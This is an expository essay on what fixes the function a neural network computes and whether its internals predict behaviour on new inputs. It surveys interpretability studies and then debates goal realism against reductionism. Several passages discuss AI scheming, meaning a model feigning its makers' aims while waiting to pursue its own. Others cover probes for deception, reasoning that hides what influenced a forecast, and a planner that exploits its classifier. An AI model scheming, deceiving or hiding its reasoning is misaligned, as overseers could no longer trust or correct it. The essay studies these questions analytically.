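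If we opened the calculator and found a circuit that stored all three digits of 125, that would be some evidence that the calculator adds and its display is too small. But the manufacturer might have reused the circuit from a larger model, and a cheaper calculator might store only two digits.

We would normally ask what the manufacturer intended. A car's odometer that goes from 999,999 to 0 has run out of digits, whereas a clock that goes from 12 to 1 is working as it should. But this uses a person's intention to explain the machine's function, and Kripke wanted to know what makes an intention one about addition rather than quaddition. This answer also doesn't work for brains, which nobody designed. Engineers do intend the networks they train to do certain things, but the parcel robot may have learned a goal its engineers never intended.

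### Rocks and walls as computers

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that physical facts settle even less about which function a system computes. According to the philosopher Shagrir, Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

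Putnam's trick is easy to reproduce with a rock. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. The rock's physical condition changes slightly all the time, so it is in a different condition each second. If we define "A" as the rock's first or third condition and "B" as its second or fourth, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. With other definitions, it goes through the states of a calculator adding 68 and 57.

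Nobody could use this rock to add, because they would have to work out the calculator's states before they could define the rock's. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a real implementation must also get right the transitions that nobody observes. A calculator that shows 25 for 68 + 57 would have shown 26 if someone had entered 68 + 58. The definitions of the rock's states cover only one sequence of events, not what would have happened otherwise.

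In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered that over any limited period every such system implements an automaton's trace, the series of states the automaton actually passes through. This matters for arguments about whether a computer's states could be mental states. But a trace is like a list of past sums, and Kripke had already shown that such a list fits both plus and quus.

A more direct reply is that someone with enough freedom to define states could match the unobserved transitions too. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes this argument to Putnam and notes that it depends on defining states by joining unrelated conditions with "or". Chalmers limits this freedom by requiring the physical system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

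Chalmers's condition excludes quus for a full-sized calculator that would show 125 for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever enters that sum. But like Don's dispositions, it leaves the finitude and error problems unsolved. The error problem remains because a calculator with a broken carry meets the condition for the function "add without carrying".

Shagrir raises the further problem that one system can implement several automata at once. Suppose an electronic part outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. Engineers can let high voltage stand for 1 and low for 0, or the reverse.

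| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

On the first reading the part computes "and", because it gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the second it computes "or", because it gives 1 if either input is 1. Both readings fit every transition, observed or not. The rest of the device may give a reason to prefer one reading, for example if a high voltage turns on a lamp that people read as "yes". But then the part's use in the larger device settles its function.

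### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can test these ideas on neural networks because they can read every weight and change any activation partway through a calculation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

They found two methods, which they named Clock and Pizza. Both first place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza method finds the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers. This point is in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°, and so 1.

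The Pizza method fails when the numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The centre is halfway between 1 and 7 and also halfway between 2 and 8, but the answers should be 8 and 10. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it with only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

A network gives every possible answer *c* a score and chooses the highest. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers on one circle, the scores for *a* + *b* are roughly:

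Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both formulas are highest for the right answer, except when the extra factor in the Pizza formula is 0. That factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
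| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

One network lacked adjustable attention, which lets a network vary how much each input influences the result. In that network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks with ordinary attention used the Clock method, and that the method changed fairly sharply across the designs in between. Both kinds of network could answer every test sum correctly, so their answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

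Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this account of the two networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and they trained hundreds of new ones. The supposed Clock network contained the same flat disc of points as the Pizza network, rather than the circle that the Clock method should produce. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

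Members of the same team had already argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract one. On their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one the sets share. Similarly, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

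Measurement can settle whether a layer contains a disc or a circle. But whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, which the weights don't determine. Programmers can write the same search procedure with a linked list or a queue, and whether those are one algorithm or two depends on why someone is asking.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

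Even at a fixed level of detail, many explanations can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The network had only two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output, so the researchers could search its possible explanations almost exhaustively.

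They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then assigned a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in a circuit, in every way consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out each step. They tested these candidates by causal intervention, running the network on one input, replacing some activations with those from another input, and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the network.

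Larger networks had more explanations. As layer size grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. A network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

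These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Also, a circuit that can perform the task alone may not be the one that performs it in the intact network. It is more troubling that both algorithms passed the intervention test, because researchers use such tests to find out which algorithm a network uses.

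Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem. They ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify leaving any part out. Another option is to accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

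### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers often find that a step of an algorithm corresponds to a pattern across many neurons rather than to particular neurons. They therefore transform a layer's activations into a new set of numbers before looking for the steps. The transformation is usually a linear one that rotates the space of possible activations, much as someone might turn a map to line it up with the streets.

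In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if that restriction is dropped and any reversible translation is allowed, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, with a perfect score on the intervention test. Their main assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. They also assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

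The first assumption explains why the result holds. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated translation can recover that input, carry out the algorithm, and record the result of each step. After an intervention, it can translate the altered steps back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The translation therefore performs the computation attributed to the network, just as the person who defined the rock's states had to do the sum.

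Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one, the researchers gave language models a sentence in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone. The correct next word was "Juana". The researchers tried to match the models to a simple algorithm based on the order of the names. With flexible translations, they got a perfect match even for models whose weights were still random. Those models had not learned the task, so a perfect match was no evidence that a model used the algorithm.

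Linear translations gave more informative results. In a model with 410 million weights, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear restriction in this case but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the flexible translations failed on test sentences containing names that were not in the sentences used to fit the translations. Requiring a translation to work on new examples would therefore exclude some of the spurious matches.

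One reason to favour linear translations, given in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored in linear form. Researchers have used linear translations to find many variables in language models. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols sometimes store them in a clearly non-linear form, which a linear search would miss. The standard search method is still linear, according to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026).

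The linear restriction rules out contrived descriptions of a network's activations, much as Lewis's preference for natural properties rules out contrived interpretations of a person. It would not have narrowed down the tens of thousands of circuit interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found, because each assigned an operation to a single neuron and needed no complicated translation.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify it. They make many variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then compare the variants' activations. They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built these networks by hand to use six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and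 made 100 variants of each.

On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with counting methods. The networks all did the same task with at least 96% accuracy, so their internals contained information about their methods that their answers did not. But the test only shows whether two networks work alike at a given level of detail. Someone still has to choose that level and work out what at least one of the networks is doing.

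### What the weights settle

A deterministic network's weights fix its output for every input, but they alone do not fix one correct description of what it computes. That also requires a rule about which descriptions are acceptable, and the experiments show how much the choice of description depends on that rule.

Several descriptions of a system can be true together if they differ only in detail, as "it adds by averaging points on a circle" and "it adds modulo 59" do. The choice between descriptions matters more when they disagree about which outputs are mistakes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges whether two things are the same and is wrong about only one pair, judging two different things to be the same. One could describe the network as using the ordinary method and misrepresenting that pair, or as using a slightly different method with an exception for that pair. The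 second description fits the network perfectly, and by Geiger and colleagues' definition, the network strictly implements the method with the exception.

They suggest two reasons why the ordinary method might still be the better explanation. The larger system that contains the network may treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it. The ordinary method is also simpler, and a habit of preferring simpler methods may lead to better predictions. The first reason appeals to further dispositions, outside the network, and the second to a standard for choosing between descriptions. Neither reason makes 25 a mistake for a calculator that stores only two digits, because nothing in the calculator would correct that answer and "adds modulo 100" is a simple description that predicts everything it displays. A shopkeeper who bought the calculator to add up prices would still be right to return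 it.

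## Whether a network's internals predict what it does on new inputs

The parcel robot's engineers could put a blue door near it and see what it does, but they can't test every situation in advance, and some would be dangerous to test. It would help to examine the network during ordinary deliveries and work out which way the robot will go when the red door is no longer the nearest. To do this, they need a feature of the internals that correlates with one choice and not the other. They don't have to agree on what would count as a mistake or on a single correct description of the mechanism.

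### Counting brackets or nesting them

In one experiment, researchers trained 270 very small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets as good or bad. Two rules fitted all the training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every good string in training, such as `(())`, satisfied both rules, and every bad one, such as `()))`, broke both.

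The researchers then tested the models on strings on which the rules disagree, such as `())(`. The counting rule accepts this string because it has two opening and two closing brackets. But the nesting rule rejects it because the first three brackets include more closing brackets than opening ones.

All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but their answers differed on new ones. On these, 66 models always followed the counting rule. Another 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, though only three of them always did. A further 18 accepted every new string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. No model used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers. These 18 models must have had a better method for familiar strings, which the shortcut overrode on new ones.

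The number of layers in a model made a large difference to what it learned. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and 61 of the 66 consistent counters had one layer. Two-layer models were the most likely to nest, while three-layer models varied most. The results also depended on weight decay, a form of regularisation that discourages needlessly complicated solutions by pulling the weights towards zero during training. All 18 models that used the shortcut had one layer and no weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned to count, and with the strongest setting every two-layer model learned to nest.

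Chance also affected the results, as it did for the toy robot. Changing only a model's random starting weights, or only the order of its training examples, could shift its accuracy under the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

A transformer's attention heads control how much each position in a string draws on the positions before it. The researchers looked at the end of the string, where the model gives its verdict. They counted a position as a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones. They then searched for heads that reliably treated violations differently from other positions. Some of these heads, which we can call detectors, always gave more attention to violations. Others, which we can call matchers, attended to violations if the string ended on one and to the other positions otherwise.

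The counting rule doesn't require a model to keep track of violations, so the researchers expected attention heads that track them to appear in models that use the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models that had such a head on familiar strings, 96% leaned towards the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the models that nested had no such head on familiar strings.

The researchers also tested predictions about models they had held back. They measured success by AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

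| Information used for the prediction | Training settings already seen | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen models with the same settings, the settings alone predicted the rule better than the internals did. The internals helped when the combination of settings was new. The parcel robot's engineers would have a harder task than the researchers had in either case, because they have one network and no similar ones whose behaviour they already know.

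### Removing the attention patterns

To test whether the heads that predict nesting also help the model to nest, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which in principle still allows a transformer to check nesting. Models with detectors then followed the nesting rule less often on new strings, as expected if detectors help. Models with matchers followed it more often, so the matchers had been interfering with nesting even though they predicted it.

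This reversal damages the forecast less than it seems to. The researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, information that an engineer making a forecast would not have. A quarter of the heads that were matchers on familiar strings became detectors on new ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns of either kind tended to weaken nesting.

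The intervention's effect also depended on whether the strings were familiar. It reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An engineer who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered. The researchers suggest that the models had backup methods that worked for familiar strings but not for new ones.

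They found a clearer case of prediction without causation in 79 larger transformers, which had learned to turn statements into questions. In one training example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

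These models had the same design and differed essentially only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. All of them handled familiar sentences perfectly. In 59 models, at least one attention head reliably attended to the main clause's auxiliary in those sentences. The published figures imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. But removing these heads' attention patterns changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

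### Swapping in one value

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a given prompt was correct. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had five tasks:

- find the name that a sentence doesn't repeat
- judge whether a price falls within a range
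- name the country a city is in
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- follow an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter

The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the wording of the instructions.

Their most successful method begins with a hypothesis about the steps of the task. For cities, the hypothesis is that the model derives the country from the city's name and then outputs it. The researchers search for the part of the activations that represents the country. They test each candidate by causal intervention, copying it from one prompt's run into another's.

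Suppose the model answers "Japan" to a prompt about Osaka in an unfamiliar format. The researchers copy the country value from this run into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, such as one about Paris. If the model then answers "Japan" to those prompts, it probably worked out the country for Osaka in its usual way, and the method predicts that its original answer was right. If the model doesn't reliably answer "Japan" to the familiar prompts, the original answer may have come from some other process, and the method gives it a lower score.

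The method can be used without knowing which country Osaka is in. This is useful, but a model that clearly computed "China" would also pass the test and still be wrong. The method checks whether the usual process took place, which is good evidence of a correct answer only if that process is normally accurate.

AUC-ROC measures how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Swapping in values gave the best result in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows results for the price task. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations, in this case whether the answer will be correct.

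| Method | Familiar prompts | Different currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the activations that carry the task's steps | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Swapping in values | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes did best on familiar prompts, but their performance fell much further when the currency changed. One probe read the same activations that the swapping method used, yet it did only slightly better than the other probe on the altered prompts. So on this task, the swapping method's gain came partly from testing what those activations did, not just from looking at activations that play a causal role.

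Swapping can score steadily even when the model makes many more mistakes. In a series of tests on the city task, each prompt began with two example cities from the same country, which could mislead the model about a city from somewhere else. When the examples were Vietnamese, one measure of the model's confidence scored 0.933 and swapping scored 0.932. When they were Surinamese, the model made many more mistakes and the confidence measure fell to 0.739, but swapping still scored 0.931. Swapping did worse than one confidence measure when the passages in the Harry Potter task became longer, scoring 0.860 compared with 0.931.

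### Does a predictive feature have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably indicate what it will do. They ran one model on the new prompt and checked whether its usual process had taken place. The experiment on question-forming models, which seems to be a counterexample, involved a different kind of prediction. The researchers compared many models and made their forecasts without looking at how any of them handled the new cases.

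In such a comparison, an attention pattern can predict a model's behavior without causing it, as a barometer predicts storms. Something in training may have led a model both to learn the nesting rule and to develop the attention head. The researchers suggest that matchers are either side effects of learning to nest or mechanisms that malfunction on new strings.

A feature can also affect a model's answer without being predictive. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct. They suggest this is probably because the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right.

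The researchers who studied the brackets call their position instrumentalist. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science hold that a theory can be good because it predicts well, even if it doesn't describe the hidden causes. On this view, researchers may say that a model uses the nesting rule if they can infer the rule from traces inside the model and the rule predicts what the model does. The position resembles Dennett's, though Dennett looks for patterns in behaviour. The researchers add that causal findings, too, often fit several explanations and often fail to carry over to new data.

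A realist, who thinks that interpretations should identify what produces the behaviour, can reply that a forecast may fail without warning if the behaviour's cause is unknown. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests. A probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations even if that layer doesn't produce the refusal, because something earlier in the network may affect both the activations and the refusal. If that common cause stops affecting one of them, the prediction will fail.

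Joshi and colleagues accept that a method may be useful before anyone knows why it works. But they argue that passing a test is weak evidence that the method will work in other situations, unless the test rules out mechanisms that would pass it and fail elsewhere. Engineers who know which assumption a prediction depends on can check that assumption before they use the system.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example much like the parcel robot. They imagine a translation program whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron is active whenever the program chooses a masculine Spanish word. It may respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit all the training data, and only examples outside that data, such as a female doctor, can show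 which is right. Lee and colleagues regard predicting such cases as the strongest test of an interpretation.

The bracket results give some support to each side. The attention heads predicted nesting less well under new training settings, as a realist would expect of a sign whose connection with the behaviour nobody understands. But causal evidence from interventions on familiar strings was also a poor guide to new ones. A predictive feature doesn't have to be a cause, but engineers who rely on one need some reason to think that its connection with the behaviour will still hold in the new case.

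### Tests on other models in 2026

Later experiments mostly support methods that track what influences a decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a language model with about 2 billion weights. Each version had a hidden rule for making a decision, such as whether to buy a car, based on some of ten listed facts. Another AI system saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to work out the rule so it could predict others. When the models gave no explanations, its predictions were 75.0% accurate.

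The best interpretability tool, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision, raised this to 79.7%. Tools that mainly show what information is present inside the model gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their rules truthfully, and reading those explanations gave 81.8% without examining the models' internals. The new inputs came from the same range as the old ones, so this test was easier than the one with brackets.

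In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits that each of 48 image classifiers used for different kinds of object in different visual styles. A network scored high if, for example, its circuit for dogs stayed similar across styles and remained distinct from its other circuits. Ranking the networks by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on a new style, with a correlation of 0.88. The best measure based on similarity of activations had a correlation of 0.58.

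Ordinary probes can fail badly on new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes for deception scored 1.000 on familiar data, but the best score on two new sets combined was 0.722. Most of the probes still did very well on the set that resembled their training data, where the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive. None scored above 0.706 on the other set, which involved role-playing. A different probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the role-playing set, possibly because larger models represent truth in a simpler form.

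Probes have done better at predicting what a model will do later in the same run. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to forecast events. When something influenced a forecast, the probes predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases, even when the model's written reasoning concealed the influence. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the features that predict a behaviour differ from those that detect it after it has happened. A probe trained to recognise a behaviour may therefore forecast it poorly.

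*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, announced in July 2026, that sets a harder task. Entrants must predict whether a model that has correctly solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. The organisers tried two simple methods on a reasoning model with about 8 billion weights. A probe was right 58.37% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69.23% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method tests causes, so these figures don't show how well swapping in values would work on such problems.

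### Signs of a disposition and states that steer

Dispositionalists can easily accept all these results. Models with the same record had different dispositions, and their internals provided evidence of the difference. They can also accept that this evidence may only be a sign of the disposition and not its cause, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash that doesn't cause the disease.

The error problem remains for the models that used the first-bracket shortcut. They may be following the counting rule but making mistakes on unfamiliar strings, or they may be following a mixed rule perfectly.

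Huang and colleagues' findings are the most encouraging for representationalists. The part of the activations that carries "Japan" has the same effect when researchers move it into other runs, so it is the kind of reusable part a modest representationalist looks for. When the model fails to form this part properly, its answer is more likely to be wrong. A dispositionalist can reply that this part is simply the causal basis of the model's disposition to name the right country.

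The findings about attention heads give representationalists reason for caution. Some heads that acted as matchers on familiar strings acted as detectors on new ones, so what a state tracks in familiar cases may not be what it tracks elsewhere. The heads in the question-forming models tracked the main clause's verb, but the models behaved almost the same without that attention. Suppose engineers trained a hundred parcel robots and found that those with a clear RED state usually went to the red door, even with RED switched off. The engineers could use RED to predict where a new robot would go, but they would have to find a different state to explain why it goes there.

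## Whether a trained model has goals over and above its dispositions

An engineer can predict, without mentioning a goal, that the parcel robot will stop at the blue door. The robot may have learned hundreds of separate responses to different corridors, which together tend to bring it to nearby doors. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use "goal realism" to mean the view that a trained model has an inner goal that explains what it does. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that a model has only a collection of learned responses to different situations, which people may or may not find it useful to summarize as a goal. They count Dennett as a reductionist and treat Fodor, who believed in inner symbols with definite contents, as a warning of where realism leads.

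### Counting the goals that fit

Belrose and Pope were answering an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could do well with almost any long-term goal. He concluded that in that sense there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

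Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 sums of numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million such sums, and an answer can be any of 19,999 numbers. The number of functions that get all 992 training sums right is therefore

19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup>

Nearly all of these functions resemble quus, because they match addition in training and give wrong answers elsewhere. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would almost never get a new sum right, but it learned to add new numbers. Other researchers have produced networks that fail in this way by rewarding them for getting new examples wrong, but ordinary training seldom produces such networks.

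The reply shows that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training produces. It doesn't show that training produces the intended goal, because the new sums were no longer than the old ones, and the language models that Barman and colleagues tested on longer sums did much worse.

Counting goals might make sense even if counting functions does not. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that we may treat possibilities as equally likely only at the level that explains everything else. Belrose and Pope don't accept this principle, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. These people picture a model with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. If the parcel robot worked like this, training would have to put some destination in the slot, and we could count the destinations that fit its record. But if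 the robot has only a collection of responses, there is no slot, and though we could describe it as heading for near doors, or for near doors in this building, the number of such descriptions depends on how finely we divide them.

Even if a model has a slot for a goal, some goals may be more likely than others to fill it. One reader of Belrose and Pope's post asked what counting adds once we treat simpler goals as more probable. Another answered that the two are equivalent, because a simple goal takes up less of a network's description and leaves more of it free to vary, so more networks have that goal. This reader added that scheming is a special case, because a model that understood its training and wanted almost anything in the long run would have a reason to give the right answers for now. The CoinRun agent that learned the wrong goal couldn't reason this way. The argument for scheming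 therefore needs a model that already has long-term goals and can plan for them, which counting can't establish.

### An inner mechanism or a set of habits

Belrose and Pope doubt that training would create a goal slot. They argue that a robot able to go to any destination would have to learn and remember a great deal that is useless for its job. Engineers also tend to get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from parts they trained separately. One reader replied that a system can develop distinct parts even if nothing trains them separately, as animals developed hearts and livers even though evolution selects whole animals.

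Even if a system contains an explicit objective, that objective might not be the system's goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a moderate number of plans, the choice depends as much on what the language model tends to propose as on the classifier. With an enormous number, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's weaknesses, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

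The example shows that the label of one component can mislead us about a system's goal. It also shows that knowing a system's internals can help us predict its behavior. Someone who knew how the two parts worked together might expect the endless cleaning, which they would not expect from seeing only the system's sensible plans.

This supports the main objection to Belrose and Pope, which a reader raised soon after they published. The objection is that a reductionist could reduce goals to some mechanism inside the model rather than to behaviour. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this in a footnote. They argue that an agent's goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more basic than goals. To anyone who denies this, Belrose and Pope answer that a change of goal that never affected behaviour would have no practical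 consequences.

The footnote doesn't settle the matter. Representationalists would deny its premise, since they think two robots could behave identically but have different goals. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't show that behaviour is more basic. Every difference between two diseases might show up in some possible blood test, but the diseases would still explain the results. The point about practical consequences is correct for someone who knows everything a model would ever do, but engineers don't know this, and understanding a mechanism may help them predict what the model will do in situations they haven't tested.

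Another objection is that assuming a system has a goal helps predict behavior nobody has seen from it. Suppose someone has watched an AI system play chess but has never seen it turn a pawn into a knight. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, nearly always a queen, but occasionally a knight is better. The system's past habits give no reason to expect a knight, but someone who assumes it is trying to win would expect one whenever that is the best move. The reader who gave this example added that goals can be real without being fundamental, just as nuclear explosions are real even though no exact number of splitting atoms makes one.

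Reductionists can accept most of this, because a summary of many responses may predict new ones, as Dennett's patterns do. The example does rule out a reductionism on which a goal is only a list of past moves. But the prediction will come true only if the system's responses are organised around winning, and it would fail for a system that had learned to turn every pawn into a queen.

Belrose and Pope hold that reductionism makes goals easy to predict, because a model that imitates its training data well will pursue the goals that the data illustrate. But they admit that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in situations unlike training. The parcel robot's training illustrated both goals equally well, so predicting which one it will pursue in a new situation requires answering that question.

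### Representing the world and acting in it

Nearly every theory explains belief and desire in terms of some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine the two separately and conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but that the evidence on whether they have robust dispositions to act is inconclusive.

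Their best evidence for representations comes from a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The network also played just as well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a causal intervention on the same kind of network. When researchers changed the activations to "flip" a square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board.

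Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such states satisfy the main theories of representation because they carry information, affect what the network does, and result from a training process that selects for success much as evolution does. But other researchers have suggested that the Othello network computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules. If so, it represents the board accurately but has no single goal that its moves serve, which is roughly what a goal reductionist would expect.

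The evidence about action is more mixed. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, break a large task into steps, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. This makes it natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user and believes that a certain file contains the error. But the user sets the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider the most serious challenge to the idea that it has beliefs and desires.

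They offer two replies to this last problem. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent evidence, because anyone free to add a hidden goal and a tendency to lie can make almost any behaviour fit a stable goal. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

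Instability can also have simpler explanations, such as the form in which a model receives its input. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake may come from a lack of access to the individual letters rather than an inability to count. A failure in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability or a goal, unless that lack best explains the failure.

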